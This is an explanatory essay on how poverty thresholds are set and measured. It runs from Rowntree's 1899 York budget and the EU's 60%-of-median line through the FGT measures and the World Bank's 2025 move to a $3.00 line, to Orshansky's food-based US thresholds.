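# Poverty lines, minimum income standards and basic needs: how governments and agencies define "enough"

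## What a poverty threshold is made of

A poverty threshold, or poverty line, is usually the level of income or consumption below which a government or agency counts a person or household as poor. Governments use these lines to report how many of their people are poor, decide where help should go and see whether a policy has made a difference. International bodies use them to compare countries. The World Bank, for example, counts anyone living on less than $3.00 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries, as extremely poor. Instead of setting a sum of money, an agency can list things people may lack, such as schooling or clean water, and count a person as poor if they lack enough of them. Both methods require someone to decide how much is enough.

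The practice of basing a poverty line on a household budget began, in something like its modern form, in York. In 1899 Seebohm Rowntree, a chemist and director at his family's cocoa works, launched a house-to-house survey of the city's working-class families, which he published in 1901 as *Poverty: A Study of Town Life*. Bradshaw (2000) notes in *Preface for the centennial edition of Poverty* that Rowntree was deeply impressed by Charles Booth's large surveys of London, published from 1889. But Rowntree based his line on a detailed budget. He took physiologists' estimates of the food a body requires, priced a diet at York prices, and added rent, clothing, fuel and a few sundries. Families whose total earnings could not cover this budget were in "primary" poverty. Families who could have covered it if they had not spent some of the money on other things, useful or wasteful, were in "secondary"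 poverty.

According to the Rowntree Society's *Poverty in York*, Rowntree found that 27.8% of the city's people lived below the poverty line and 9.91% were in primary poverty. The budget left nothing for a newspaper or a concert ticket, and Rowntree wrote that a family living on it "must never spend a penny on railway fare or omnibus".

Even this bare standard depended on judgement. Gazeley and Newell (2023) recalculated the primary poverty line using a household spending survey from the same period. They concluded that Rowntree had made poor assumptions about what children need and how much larger families save by sharing, and that the true share in primary poverty in York was 5 to 6%, not 10%. Changing the assumptions alone therefore removes close to half of York's primary poor from the count.

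### The decisions behind a line

Anyone who sets a poverty threshold must first decide what to measure. Income is the obvious choice, but a retired couple living off savings may have very little income and still live well, which is a reason to measure consumption instead. A farming family may handle little cash and eat what it grows, so when the economist Joel Greer studied food poverty in Kenya around 1980, he counted own-grown food as part of a household's income. Measuring either income or consumption turns many different goods into a single sum of money. *The framework*, a chapter on measuring poverty in several dimensions at once, treats this common unit of account as the distinguishing feature of the one-dimensional approach. An agency that doubts whether money can stand in for health or schooling can count deprivations directly, or ask people whether they have enough.

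Whoever sets a threshold must also decide whom it describes and over what period. Surveys mostly record what a household has, but poverty statistics describe individuals, so statisticians convert one to the other with an equivalence scale (a set of weights for household size and composition). Gazeley and Newell's correction was largely of this kind. The period matters because people's circumstances change. Rowntree found that a labourer's life alternated between want and comparative plenty, so surveys taken in a good year and a bad year will classify the same man differently.

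A threshold also needs a cut-off, which different people may set. Rowntree relied on scientists for the food and on his own estimates for much of the rest. Other lines come from statisticians' conventions, panels of ordinary citizens or survey respondents, and the reasons for trusting each of these groups differ.

### Absolute and relative lines

An absolute line, such as Rowntree's, keeps the same purchasing power whatever happens to average incomes. A relative line moves with incomes because the agency sets it as a share of typical income.

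The European Union uses a relative line. *At-risk-of-poverty rate* (2025), from the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, defines a person as at risk of poverty if their disposable income, after social transfers and adjustment by an equivalence scale, is below 60% of their country's median (the income of the person in the middle of the distribution). Yanatma (2025), in *Income needed to avoid poverty*, reports that more than 72 million people, or 16.2% of the EU's population, fell below this line in 2024. For the EU as a whole, Inbox.lv's *Europeans on the Brink of Poverty* gives a median of €21,582 a year, 60% of which is €12,949, or about €1,079 a month. But each country has its own median and therefore its own line, so a person could be below the line in one country and above it in another on the same income.

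Suppose four people have incomes of 60, 90, 150 and 200. The median is 120, so a relative line set at 60% of the median is 72, and only the person on 60 is poor. Under an absolute line of 100, the person on 90 is poor too. If everyone's income doubles, the absolute line stays at 100 and nobody is below it. The relative line doubles to 144, so the poorest person, who now has 120, is still poor.

Many people find that acceptable, since being far behind one's neighbours is a hardship of its own. The reverse case is harder to accept. If the person on 150 in the original four loses a third of that income and drops to 100, the median falls to 95 and the relative line to 57. Nobody is then counted as poor, although the person on 60 has gained nothing. Eurostat warns in its glossary that the indicator shows low income in comparison with other residents, "which does not necessarily imply a low standard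 of living". An absolute line has the opposite problem, because general living standards move away from it if an agency leaves it unchanged for long enough. A line based on a budget with no room for a bus fare would presumably count almost nobody in York as poor today, but few people would take that as proof that everyone there has enough.

The 60% figure is a convention, not a calculation based on the cost of rent or food, and the poverty count is quite sensitive to it. Trading Economics' *Dispersion around the at Risk of Poverty threshold* (2026), which republishes Eurostat data, shows 16.3% of the EU's people below the 60% line in 2025. Trading Economics gives 9.9% for a line at 50% of the median and, in a companion series, 24.0% for a line at 70%. Eurostat also calculates versions from the mean, which, unlike the median, is pulled up by very high incomes. If the income of the richest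 of the four people went from 200 to 400, a line at 60% of the mean would rise from 75 to 105, and the person on 90 would become poor with no change in their own income. The EU also uses a broader indicator of poverty or social exclusion, in which Eurostat adds people who are severely deprived of material goods and people in households that do very little paid work, and counts each person only once.

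### Identifying the poor and adding them up

A poverty line sorts people into poor and not poor, but it does not measure how much poverty there is. In *Issues in the Measurement of Poverty*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) separates these two tasks into identification (who are the poor?) and aggregation (how should their circumstances combine into one measure?). Textbooks have kept this division. *Counting Approaches*, on measures that count deprivations, adds an earlier step, choosing what to measure.

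Until the mid-1970s most of the argument was about identification, or where to draw the line. Sen's *Poverty* (1976) turned attention to aggregation, or how to combine the incomes of the poor into one measure. The headcount ratio, the share of people below the threshold, was and still is the usual summary figure. Sen proposed that a good measure should rise when a poor person's income falls (the monotonicity axiom) and when a poor person gives income to a less poor one (the transfer axiom). The headcount fails both. For example, if the line is 100 and a person's income drops from 60 to 30, the number of poor people stays the same.

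Sen's own index met the conditions by weighting each poor person's shortfall by rank: among ten poor people the poorest gets a weight of ten, the next nine, and so on. It had two drawbacks in use. One person's weight depended on how many other poor people there were, and the index for a country did not break down neatly into indices for its regions. That second drawback mattered to Erik Thorbecke, an economist at Cornell who was advising on a Kenyan development plan and needed to know where the country's poor households were. He, his student Greer and the theorist James Foster worked out an alternative, and Thorbecke, Foster and Greer (1984), in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*, published it. It is now the standard family of poverty measures, known as FGT after its inventors' initials:

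Pα = (1/n) × Σ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α

Here z is the poverty line, yᵢ is the income of poor person i, n is the size of the whole population, and the sum includes only the poor. The expression (z − yᵢ)/z is that person's shortfall as a share of the line. The analyst chooses the exponent α, and a larger α puts more weight on the deepest shortfalls.

If the four incomes are the same, 60, 90, 150 and 200, and the absolute line is 100, two people are poor, with shortfalls of 0.4 and 0.1 of the line.

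With α = 0, every poor person contributes 1, however large the shortfall, so the headcount ratio is P₀ = (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

With α = 1, P₁ = (0.4 + 0.1)/4 = 0.125. This is the poverty gap. Multiplying it by the line (100) and the number of people (4) gives 50, the cost of raising both poor people's incomes exactly to 100.

With α = 2, the squared gap is P₂ = (0.16 + 0.01)/4 = 0.0425. The poorest person's shortfall is four times the other poor person's, so it now counts sixteen times as much.

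If the poorest person now gives 10 to the next poorest, the incomes become 50, 100, 150 and 200. Only one person is below the line, so the headcount, the most familiar measure of poverty, halves to 0.25 even though the poorest person is now worse off. The poverty gap stays at 0.125 because the total shortfall is the same. The squared gap rises to 0.25/4 = 0.0625.

The result depends on whether someone exactly on the line counts as poor. In their 2010 retrospective, *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, Foster, Greer and Thorbecke do not count that person as poor, and the example follows them. In their original paper, they had followed Sen and counted the person as poor. Under that rule, the headcount would stay at 0.5 until the recipient got one more penny. The squared gap comes out at 0.0625 under either rule. Sen's index, in the form given in the retrospective, starts at 0.1625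 and rises to 0.1875 if the person on the line counts as poor, but falls to 0.125 if not.

A similar thing happens when an agency has money to hand out, say 10 to give to one of the two poor people.

| Incomes | Headcount | Poverty gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90, 150, 200 (at the start) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0425 |
| 60, 100, 150, 200 (10 to the person on 90) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 70, 90, 150, 200 (10 to the person on 60) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

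An agency judged by the poverty headcount has a strong incentive to help someone whose income is 90 percent of the poverty line, but gets no credit for helping someone at 60 percent who stays below it. An agency judged by the poverty gap has no reason to prefer either, and one judged by the squared gap does best by helping the poorest. Under pressure to reduce the headcount, even well-meaning officials may favour people just under the line, because a small budget can lift only them across it.

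The FGT measures also break down by group, which was the reason for using them in Kenya. If the people on 60 and 150 live in one village and those on 90 and 200 in another, each village has a headcount of 0.5. Their squared gaps are 0.08 and 0.005, which average to the overall 0.0425. A planner who saw only the headcounts would treat the villages alike, although poverty is deeper in the first.

The headcount is still used despite all this, and a decent reason for keeping it is that anybody can understand that half the people are poor. Foster and colleagues recount that Sudhir Anand, in his work on Malaysia in the 1970s, noticed that a value of Sen's index told a reader little unless it was compared with other values. The same is true of a squared gap of 0.0425.

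### What a line commits its user to

Drawing a line and sending help to the people below it seems to take a side in a philosophical argument about who should get what. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, illustrates the positions with a choice between feeding a starving stranger and feeding one who is slightly hungry. A utilitarian feeds the starving stranger if that produces more total benefit. A prioritarian does so because a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and an egalitarian because it narrows the gap between the two. A sufficientarian does so because the starving stranger is further from having enough, and claims to help weaken as people get near that point.

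In 1987 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended sufficiency, the view that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter that some had more than others. Casal pointed out in 2007 that this combines two claims. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to reach the threshold and escape deprivation. The negative thesis is that once they have, other distributive principles, such as equality and priority for the worse off, are irrelevant. Casal observes that few authors reject the positive thesis entirely, but she thinks the combination faces decisive objections, at least among people of the same generation. The negative thesis is the contested one because it implies that if everybody in a country had at least enough, a government with a windfall to distribute would have no reason of fairness to favour those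 who only just had enough over its billionaires.

Using a poverty line commits someone at most to the positive thesis. A government can consistently pay a benefit to everyone under the line and also tax the rich heavily because it objects to inequality. A poverty measure does not register changes higher up, but this only reflects what the statistic covers. If the richest of the four people went from 200 to 2,000, all three FGT figures for the absolute line would stay the same. *Why not More Equality?* distinguishes agnosticism about the inequalities that remain above a threshold from indifference to them, and someone who publishes a headcount need only be agnostic. Even the positive thesis is optional. A utilitarian could use the line as a rough guide to where an extra euro does most good, and a statistical office could publish it as plain description.

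Many philosophers who find thresholds important have given up the negative thesis. Timmer (2021) describes the alternative as a shift thesis, under which the reasons for helping people change, but do not disappear, once they have enough. This seems closer to how governments behave, since few of them disregard households entirely once they cross the line.

The positive thesis does not support a bare headcount target either. Some critics read sufficiency as the aim of getting as many people as possible just past the threshold. Benbaji, who defends sufficiency in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (2005), calls the view "obviously unacceptable" on that reading, because it implies that if two people could never reach the threshold, it would not matter that one of them died in agony at ten. The table above shows a milder version of the same mistake. Someone who thinks it urgent that people escape deprivation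 has no reason to pass over the person on 60, who is the more deprived of the two.

The positive thesis requires the line to fall at a point that matters in people's lives. Casal argues that needs can supply such a point because they can be fully met. Past a certain amount, more food does a hungry person no further good as food. Income has no such stopping point, which is why she thinks thresholds on a continuous scale of resources or welfare look arbitrary. Rowntree's budget was severe, but it tied the line to what a body requires. It is much less clear whether 60% of a median marks anything comparable, and officials can move the line to 50% or 70% without learning anything new about what people need.

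## The World Bank's international poverty line

The best-known poverty line is the World Bank's. The Bank has published estimates of extreme poverty since 1990, and the United Nations uses them to track the first of its Sustainable Development Goals, ending poverty by 2030. Since June 2025 the line has been $3.00 per person per day. Bank staff set it by converting the poorest countries' national poverty lines into a common currency and taking the median, rather than by working out what a person needs, as Rowntree did. The governments of those countries therefore decide how much is enough, and most disputes about the line concern how the Bank turns their national lines into a single figure.

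### How the Bank arrives at $3.00

National poverty lines are hard to compare because they are set in local currencies, and one country may have many lines for different regions and household sizes. Bank staff therefore work backwards from each country's official poverty rate to a single line in dollars. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) uses Ethiopia as an example. In 2015 the Ethiopian government counted 23.5% of its people as poor. In the Bank's figures on household consumption, 23.5% of Ethiopians lived on $2.59 a day or less, so the Bank uses $2.59 as Ethiopia's line. Where the Bank's databases hold no official rate for a European country, staff use Eurostat's at-risk-of-poverty rate instead, according to the notes to the code in the World Bank's *Replicability package for PRWP* (2025). For the 2025 update, the Bank had 1,747 lines of this kind from 163 countries.

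Staff then choose the line for each country that is closest in time to the latest international price survey. The International Comparison Program, based at the Bank, runs the survey and collected prices in 176 countries for 2021. It uses these prices to calculate purchasing power parities (PPPs), conversion rates that make a sum of money buy the same amount of goods and services in different countries. Market exchange rates would not do this, because services such as haircuts, which are not traded across borders, usually cost less where wages are low.

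Finally, the Bank keeps only the countries that it classed as low-income in the year their line dates from, and takes the median of their lines. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), 23 countries qualified, with lines from about $1.50 to $5 a day. The median was $3.04, Burkina Faso's line for 2022, which staff rounded to the nearest ten cents, giving $3.00.

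The World Bank's international poverty line of $3.00 a day represents what three dollars would buy in the United States. Data For India's *The World Bank's estimates of poverty in India* gives a conversion rate of 20.09 rupees to the purchasing power parity (PPP) dollar, so the line is about 60 rupees a day in India at 2021 prices. At a market exchange rate of around 90 rupees to the dollar, three dollars would be worth about 270 rupees.

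The Bank counts the poor by applying this one figure to household surveys from every country, using national price indices to convert each survey's amounts to 2021 prices. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, 10.1% of the world, lived below the line in 2024, the latest year with enough survey data. It projects 9.8% for 2026, which is more than 800 million people. The rate is below 5% in every region except Sub-Saharan Africa and the region covering the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, where it is rising.

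### From $1.00 to $3.00

In 1990 researchers converted the national lines of some of the world's poorest countries into dollars at 1985 PPPs and found that six of them came to about $1 a day, which became the original dollar-a-day line. The Bank has revised it several times as new price surveys came out. *How the new international poverty lines were derived*, a box in a Bank report, traces it through $1.08 at 1993 prices, $1.25 at 2005 prices and $1.90 at 2011 prices. In 2022 it became $2.15 at 2017 prices. Part of the increase from $1.00 is due to the falling value of the dollar.

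The World Bank changed its rule for choosing the typical line. It set the $1.25 line by averaging the national lines of the 15 poorest countries in a set of 75, and the $1.90 line by converting those same 15 lines at the new prices. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2022) says that limited data determined the choice of 15, and dates the lines to the 1990s. World Bank staff also worried that an error in any one line could distort the mean of so few, since one wrong figure at the top or bottom shifts a mean but usually not a median.

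So for the 2022 update the Bank instead took the median of the national poverty lines of 28 low-income countries. Jolliffe, Mahler and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of the 2017 PPPs on the International Poverty Line*, varied the set of countries and lines and kept getting a figure close to $2.15. When the Bank raised the line again in 2025, it said that the method had not changed since 1990. The principle of judging extreme poverty by the standards of the poorest countries has not changed, but the current calculation dates only from 2022.

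The median can shift when just a few countries leave the low-income group. Our World in Data reports that low-income countries' poverty lines now cluster around two values, about $2.00 and about $3.40. The median, $3.04, falls between them, where there are fewer lines. If two countries from the upper cluster grew rich enough to leave the group, the median would move from the twelfth-lowest line to the eleventh, which could be noticeably lower. The Central African Republic's line, for example, is $2.82.

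Small differences like this change the poverty count by millions of people. According to the Bank's data as of August 2025, about 545 million people lived on less than $2.40 a day in 2024, and 817 million on less than $3.00. Between those two points, each extra cent on the line adds roughly 4.5 million people to the count. At that rate, rounding $3.04 down to $3.00 left out about 18 million.

### Why the line jumped in 2025

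When the Bank moved its poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, its estimate of extreme poverty in 2022 rose by 125 million people, from 9.0% to 10.5% of the world's population. The new estimate combined new prices, national lines and household surveys, and the effect varied considerably by region. The figures below are from the World Bank (2025) and are in millions of people.

| Region | Poor in 2022, old estimate | Poor in 2022, new estimate | Change |
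|---|---|---|---|
| East and Southern Africa | 314 | 391 | +77 |
| Western and Central Africa | 134 | 168 | +34 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 20 | 54 | +34 |
| South Asia | 186 | 142 | −45 |
| Rest of the world | 58 | 84 | +26 |
| World | 713 | 838 | +125 |

Price changes explain less than half of the rise in the line from $2.15 to $3.00. American prices rose about 11% between 2017 and 2021, which alone would have raised the line to $2.38. The new PPPs also changed the estimated cost of living in poor countries relative to the United States, and the two changes together would have raised it to $2.46. The Bank puts the price effect at about $0.35, presumably because it rounds $2.46 to $2.50, and attributes the remaining $0.50 largely to higher national lines. Before rounding, the new line is $3.04, so prices explain 31 cents of an 89-cent rise. Revised national lines, along with some changes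 in which countries count as low-income, explain most of the other 58 cents.

Several governments had raised their poverty lines steeply since the previous update. Mali's went from $1.95 to $3.41, Togo's from $2.17 to $3.51 and Burkina Faso's from $2.16 to $3.04, while Niger's rose more modestly, from $1.87 to $2.39. The earlier figures are in 2017 dollars and the later ones in 2021 dollars, so some of the increase is inflation. Because several of these lines had been close to the old median, the median rose too.

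The Bank says the lines changed because these governments had improved their surveys, and that the new lines "do not reflect rising ambitions". *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning (Foster here is the Bank economist Elizabeth Foster, not the James Foster of the FGT measures). A better survey asks about more things, such as meals eaten away from home, so it records more consumption even if households live as before. Low-income countries mostly build their lines from the cost of food plus an allowance for other necessities. They base the allowance on what surveyed households spend, so the line rises when recorded spending does.

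This is a plausible account of what happened in West Africa, and Our World in Data accepts it, though largely because of the Bank's own research. But that doesn't make the new line a neutral correction when the Bank applies it everywhere. Suppose an old survey recorded a family's consumption as 100 and the national line was 90. A better survey records the same family at 130, and the government raises the line to 117. The family is above the line in both cases, so the revision has worked as intended. But if the Bank then uses 117 in a neighbouring country that still has the old survey, an identical family there, recorded at 100, is now counted as poor.

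The regional figures look consistent with this. The improved surveys came mostly from West Africa, yet the number of people counted as poor rose more than twice as much in East and Southern Africa as in Western and Central Africa. The comparison isn't conclusive, because PPPs changed by different amounts in different countries and the Bank had no recent survey for Nigeria, the largest country in the western group.

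India shows the same mismatch in reverse. Its older surveys asked people to recall everything they had consumed over 30 days. The 2022–23 survey asked about perishable food over 7 days and a few rarely bought items over a year, and people report more consumption that way. India has not set a national line since 2014, so no Indian line rose to match, and none fed into the Bank's figures. Measured consumption rose and measured poverty fell. Moatsos (2025) reports in *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* that Foster and colleagues found the new survey data removed 125 million Indians from the count while the switch to 2021 PPPs added 48 million, a net fall of 77 million. Outside India, the revision therefore added about 200 million people.

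Poverty lines may also have risen because they became more ambitious, which is harder to rule out than the Bank's wording suggests. An allowance based on what households actually spend rises when a survey improves, and also when people near the line begin to live a little better. A statistical office could separate the two only by running the old and new questionnaires side by side, as India did in 2011–12, and checking whether the line rose by more than measured consumption. The Bank does accept that rising standards partly explain the increase in its lines for middle-income countries.

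The $3.00 line is higher in real terms than the line it replaced. If the line had only kept pace with inflation, the Bank's new data would show about 540 million people in extreme poverty in 2024, roughly a fifth fewer than the 692 million it had estimated before the update. At $3.00, the same data showed 817 million. The Bank later raised its 2024 estimate to 847 million in March 2026, then lowered it to 824 million that September.

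The revision makes progress since 1990 look faster, because it added six percentage points to the poverty rate for 1990 and only 1.5 to the rate for 2022. The Bank now says that 1.5 billion people escaped extreme poverty between those years, up from its earlier figure of 1.3 billion. The revision also puts the Bank further from its target of 3% or less by 2030, as it projected a rate of 9% for that year.

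### Lines for countries that are no longer so poor

The World Bank added two higher poverty lines in 2017. Its *Measuring Poverty* explains that about nine in ten of the world's extremely poor people lived in low-income countries in 1990, but three-quarters of the world's population now lives in middle-income countries. Like the lowest line, each higher line is the median of the national poverty lines in a group of countries. The line is $4.20 a day for lower-middle-income countries and $8.30 for upper-middle-income countries. Before June 2025 they were $3.65 and $6.85.

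In a country like India, the poverty rate depends heavily on which of the three lines is used. In 2022, 5.3% of Indians were poor at $3.00 a day (about 60 rupees), 24% at $4.20 (about 85 rupees), and more than 80% at $8.30 (about 170 rupees). India is a lower-middle-income country, so $4.20 is the usual comparison. But Data For India points out that the $4.20 line is based on older national lines than the other two, and would probably be higher if more countries had updated theirs.

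The Bank also publishes a societal poverty line, which rises with a country's own income. In 2017 PPP dollars, Jolliffe and colleagues define it as

societal line = the larger of $2.15 and ($1.15 + 50% of median daily consumption).

In a country where the median person lives on $2 a day, $1.15 plus half the median comes to exactly $2.15, so the fixed minimum applies in any poorer country. If the median is $10, the line is $6.15. If everyone's consumption in that country then rises by a tenth, the median becomes $11 and the line $6.65, an increase of about 8%. Because the line rises by less than consumption, someone who was poor on $6.10 now has $6.71 and is no longer poor.

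The societal poverty line differs from the EU's 60% line because it includes a constant $1.15. If all incomes grow at the same rate, the poverty rate stays the same under the EU line but can still fall under the societal line, though more slowly than under a fixed line. The constant matters a great deal in poor countries but hardly at all in rich ones. At a median of $60 a day, the societal line is $31.15, close to a plain 50% relative line.

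### What a PPP dollar buys

All these lines depend on PPPs, which average prices across everything households buy. The economist Sanjay Reddy and the philosopher Thomas Pogge are the best-known proponents of the objection that poor people do not buy the average mix. In a country where food that costs $1 in America costs 40 rupees, and services that cost $1 in America cost 10, the geometric average with equal weights is 20 rupees to the dollar. A line of $3.00 then comes to 60 rupees, which buys $6.00 worth of services, such as haircuts and bus rides, or $1.50 worth of food. Someone who lives on 60 rupees and spends nearly all of it on food can therefore buy much less than $3.00 would buy in America.

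Reddy and Pogge add that a country's PPP depends partly on prices and spending patterns in other countries. A change in what rich countries consume can therefore raise or lower India's poverty line in rupees, and with it the number of Indians counted as poor, even if nothing changes in India.

The Bank has partly addressed this objection. It uses PPPs for household consumption rather than for the whole economy. Because price collectors visit towns more than villages, it estimates separate rural and urban rates for China, India and Indonesia. For the 2017 round it also replaced the official rates of 14 countries with its own. But these rates still aren't based specifically on what poor people buy. They are also imprecise. Angus Deaton, an economist who has worked on these price comparisons for decades, put the relative error in China's 2011 rate at about 15%, which on a $3.00 line would be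 45 cents in either direction.

A more basic complaint is that nobody has said what the line is supposed to buy. Casal argued that a threshold based on needs can be set at the point where those needs are met, whereas income has no such natural point. An average of national poverty lines may not match the cost of meeting any particular set of needs. In 2017 the economic historian Robert Allen tested this by calculating the cost of basic needs directly. He worked out the cheapest diet that would meet nutritional requirements in each of 20 countries at local prices, then added housing, clothing and fuel. His lines for the developing countries averaged $1.88 a day, almost exactly the Bank's $1.90.

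This is decent evidence that the Bank's figure was about right on average. But Allen's individual lines varied with the cost of rent or heating. For about half the countries, his method gave a higher poverty rate than the Bank's. In any one country, $1.90 could be too little for a minimum diet and housing, or somewhat more than enough.

Moatsos, who works on global poverty at Maastricht University, used European data to test the effect of a single poverty line. Researchers at the European Commission had already priced a comparable minimum budget for each EU country. To imitate the Bank's approach, he replaced their separate lines with one line for the whole Union, $21.82 a day in 2021 PPP dollars. The measured number of poor people fell by 82% in Finland and by 53% in Belgium, and rose by 56% in Romania. The error in the poverty rate averaged nearly 7 percentage points across the countries,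 when the average rate was only 15%. The 23 countries behind the international line have far worse data and less similar economies than EU countries, and the standard deviation of their national lines is over half the mean.

In its 2025 guidance, the World Bank says that national lines are the right standard for judging a single country or deciding who should get help there, and that the international line is for tracking global goals and comparing countries. Moatsos also thinks no country should base its policy on the international line. But the Bank publishes country figures at that line, and where a government has not updated its own line, as in India, people tend to use the Bank's figures instead.

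### Whether the line stays still

The most notorious revision followed the 2005 price survey. Deaton showed that the new line and the new prices had together added half a billion people to the Bank's estimate of the poor for 1993. He attributed the increase more to the new line than to the new prices. The reference group of countries whose national lines are averaged had changed, and India, which had an unusually low line, was no longer in it. If three countries have lines of $1.00, $1.20 and $1.40, the average is $1.20. If the country with the $1.00 line then becomes too rich for the group, the average rises to $1.30, and the estimate of global poverty rises because a poor country has become less poor. Deaton and Aten later argued that the 2005 prices were themselves wrong, because the method of linking regions had overstated the cost of living in most developing countries.

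The Bank seems to have this particular problem under better control. It now classifies each country by its income in the year its poverty line dates from, and it uses a median, which changes less than a mean when one extreme value is lost. Five countries, including Nepal and Zimbabwe, had moved out of the low-income group by the 2025 update, but this made little difference because their lines had been spread above and below the median.

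In 2016 a commission set up by the Bank and chaired by the British economist Anthony Atkinson recommended that the Bank stop redrawing the line until 2030. The Bank would convert $1.90 into each country's currency once, then adjust it only for the inflation that poor people in that country faced. The commission feared that new PPP rounds would otherwise "shift the goalposts". Its 21 recommendations also included publishing an estimate of the total error in the Bank's poverty figures and adding a second indicator based on the cost of basic needs.

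The Bank reserved the right to adopt new PPPs before 2030 if the methods behind them had "substantially stabilized" over at least two rounds. In 2022 Jolliffe and colleagues argued that they had, and showed that the switch to 2017 PPPs had little effect. It cut the global poverty rate for 2017 from 9.3% to 9.1%, or by 15 million people, and left the rates for 2010, 2012 and 2015 essentially the same. The same defence doesn't work for the 2025 change, because the Bank's condition concerned price methods and most of the 2025 increase came from national lines. The standard changed in the way the commission had feared. The Bank still publishes the series at 2017 prices and lets users of its database choose any line, so a reader can keep to the old standard.

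The Bank agreed that the idea of total error was important but decided not to pursue it for the foreseeable future. It rejected the basic-needs indicator, saying that telling countries how to measure poverty would be "paternalistic and disrespectful". Moatsos finds this hard to accept because the Bank already publishes poverty figures for those countries that are very different from the figures based on their own poverty lines. He suggests offering governments a range of options within a common framework, which most poor countries already use in some form. That seems a fair answer to the worry about paternalism, although someone would still have to decide which diet and how many square metres of housing to include in the framework.

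Moatsos illustrates this instability with India in 2011, where the Bank has estimated extreme poverty at 22.83% using 2011 prices, 16.22% using 2017 prices and 27.12% using 2021 prices. He is right that these updates cannot have changed how India's poor lived in 2011, but prices are not the only reason the figures differ. The Bank links the 16.22% figure to its switch to the newer consumption measure, which records more spending, so part of the first drop comes from the survey. The later rise to 27.12% is better evidence for his point because both estimates use the newer measure. On those figures, new prices and a higher line reclassified about one Indian in nine as having been extremely poor in 2011.

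### The case for an upper line

Some economists think the $3.00 line is far too low. Many rich countries set their own lines at roughly ten times that level. Our World in Data puts Britain's at $32.45 a day and Norway's at $43.16. In *Raising the bar*, Pritchett and Viarengo propose that the Bank keep its lowest line and add an upper one of at least $21.50 a day in 2017 PPP dollars. They want the upper line to mark the point above which nobody could reasonably call a person poor, and they use two tests to set it. People above the line should have a decent level of material well-being by global standards, and an extra dollar should add little to that well-being. They conclude that the Bank's line for upper-middle-income countries, then $6.85, fails both tests.

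In their second test, they try to find by measurement the kind of stopping point that Casal thinks income does not have. The result is not very precise, since they say "at least" $21.50 and sometimes much more. Part of the figure's appeal was that it was exactly ten times the old $2.15 line, but this is no longer true after the 2025 revision. Inflation alone would raise $21.50 to nearly $24, about eight times the new line. Pritchett and Viarengo call the 2025 lines "just inflation updates", which is wrong for all three. Even the upper two rose by 15% and 21%, against inflation of 11%.

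In Denmark, 2.8% of people live below a line of $21.50 a day, compared with 97.5% in Indonesia and 99.5% in Pakistan. In both Indonesia and Pakistan, less than 5% live below $2.15. Pritchett and Viarengo argue that a low line encourages donors to treat such countries as having nearly eliminated poverty, and shifts attention toward targeted transfers and away from growth that would raise incomes more widely.

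A poverty line as high as $21.50 a day barely distinguishes among poor countries or among the people in them. In Malawi, 99.9% of people are below it and 70.5% are below $2.15. If everyone in the second group doubled their consumption, they would all still be below $4.30, and the headcount at $21.50 would not change. The poverty gap would fall somewhat, so anyone who adopted the higher line would need to report the gap as well as the headcount.

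## National poverty lines built from the cost of food

Most of the governments whose poverty lines are used to set the World Bank's $3.00 line start with food, as Rowntree did. Nutritionists can say roughly how much a person needs to eat, but nobody can say with similar authority how much rent, clothing or travel a person needs. Once statisticians have priced a diet, they usually add an allowance for everything else based on what households spend rather than on what they need. Disputes over these lines are mostly about whose spending statisticians should copy and whether they should update the allowance when spending changes.

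### Three times the cost of a diet

Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the US Social Security Administration, developed the American version in 1963 and 1964. *The Development of the Orshansky Poverty Thresholds* (Fisher, 1992) reports that she wanted to compare how often different kinds of families with children fell into poverty, not to design a national measure. She had written about complete budgets in 1959 and knew she could have priced one, but food was the only essential with a generally accepted standard.

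The standard came from the Department of Agriculture, whose dietitians had drawn up food plans at four levels of cost. Orshansky calculated one set of thresholds from the low-cost plan and another from the cheaper economy plan, which the department intended for "temporary or emergency use when funds are low". She multiplied the cost of the food by three because a 1955 survey had found that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food. For a nonfarm family of two adults and two children, The American Prospect (1994) gives thresholds of $3,165 a year on the economy plan and $3,995 on the low-cost plan.

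The one-third was the average share that families at all incomes spent on food, though people often assume it was the share poor families spent. Orshansky imagined an average family that had to cut back, and assumed that it would cut food and everything else in the same proportion. When its food spending had fallen to the cost of the economy plan, she took the rest of its budget to be minimal but adequate too. She had no data showing that families economise like this, and Engel's law, which she cited herself, suggests that they don't. The law, named after the nineteenth-century German statistician Ernst Engel, is that the share of income spent on food falls as income rises. A family that loses income therefore usually cuts other spending by a larger proportion than food.

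The multiplier also depended on how a survey asked about food spending. A Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of 1960–61 would have given a multiplier of just over four, because it asked about a year's food spending in less detail and people reported spending less. The economy plan for the family of four cost $1,055, so a multiplier of four would have put the line at $4,220, above the line based on the better diet. Families who spent the economy plan's amount on food had only about an even chance of eating a fair diet or better, and one chance in ten of eating a good one. Orshansky therefore claimed only to have measured "how much, on an average, is too little".

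### How the line became official and stopped moving

President Johnson announced his War on Poverty in January 1964, and the new Office of Economic Opportunity needed a definition of poverty. It adopted the lower set of thresholds in May 1965. In 1968 the Social Security Administration tried to raise them slightly to keep up with rising living standards, but the Bureau of the Budget forbade it. In 1969 a committee decided to adjust the thresholds only for consumer prices, and that August the bureau made them the government's official statistical definition of poverty (Fisher 1997, *The Development and History of the U.S. Poverty Thresholds*).

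In 1973 another group of officials recommended working out a new food plan and a new multiplier every ten years, which would generally have raised the line. The government did not act on this and has made only small changes since. For example, officials narrowed in stages, and in 1981 abolished, the difference between the thresholds for farm families and everyone else. Orshansky had set the farm thresholds at 60% of the others because farm families grew so much of their own food. The line for two adults and two children, $32,649 in 2025, still reflects what American families spent on food in 1955.

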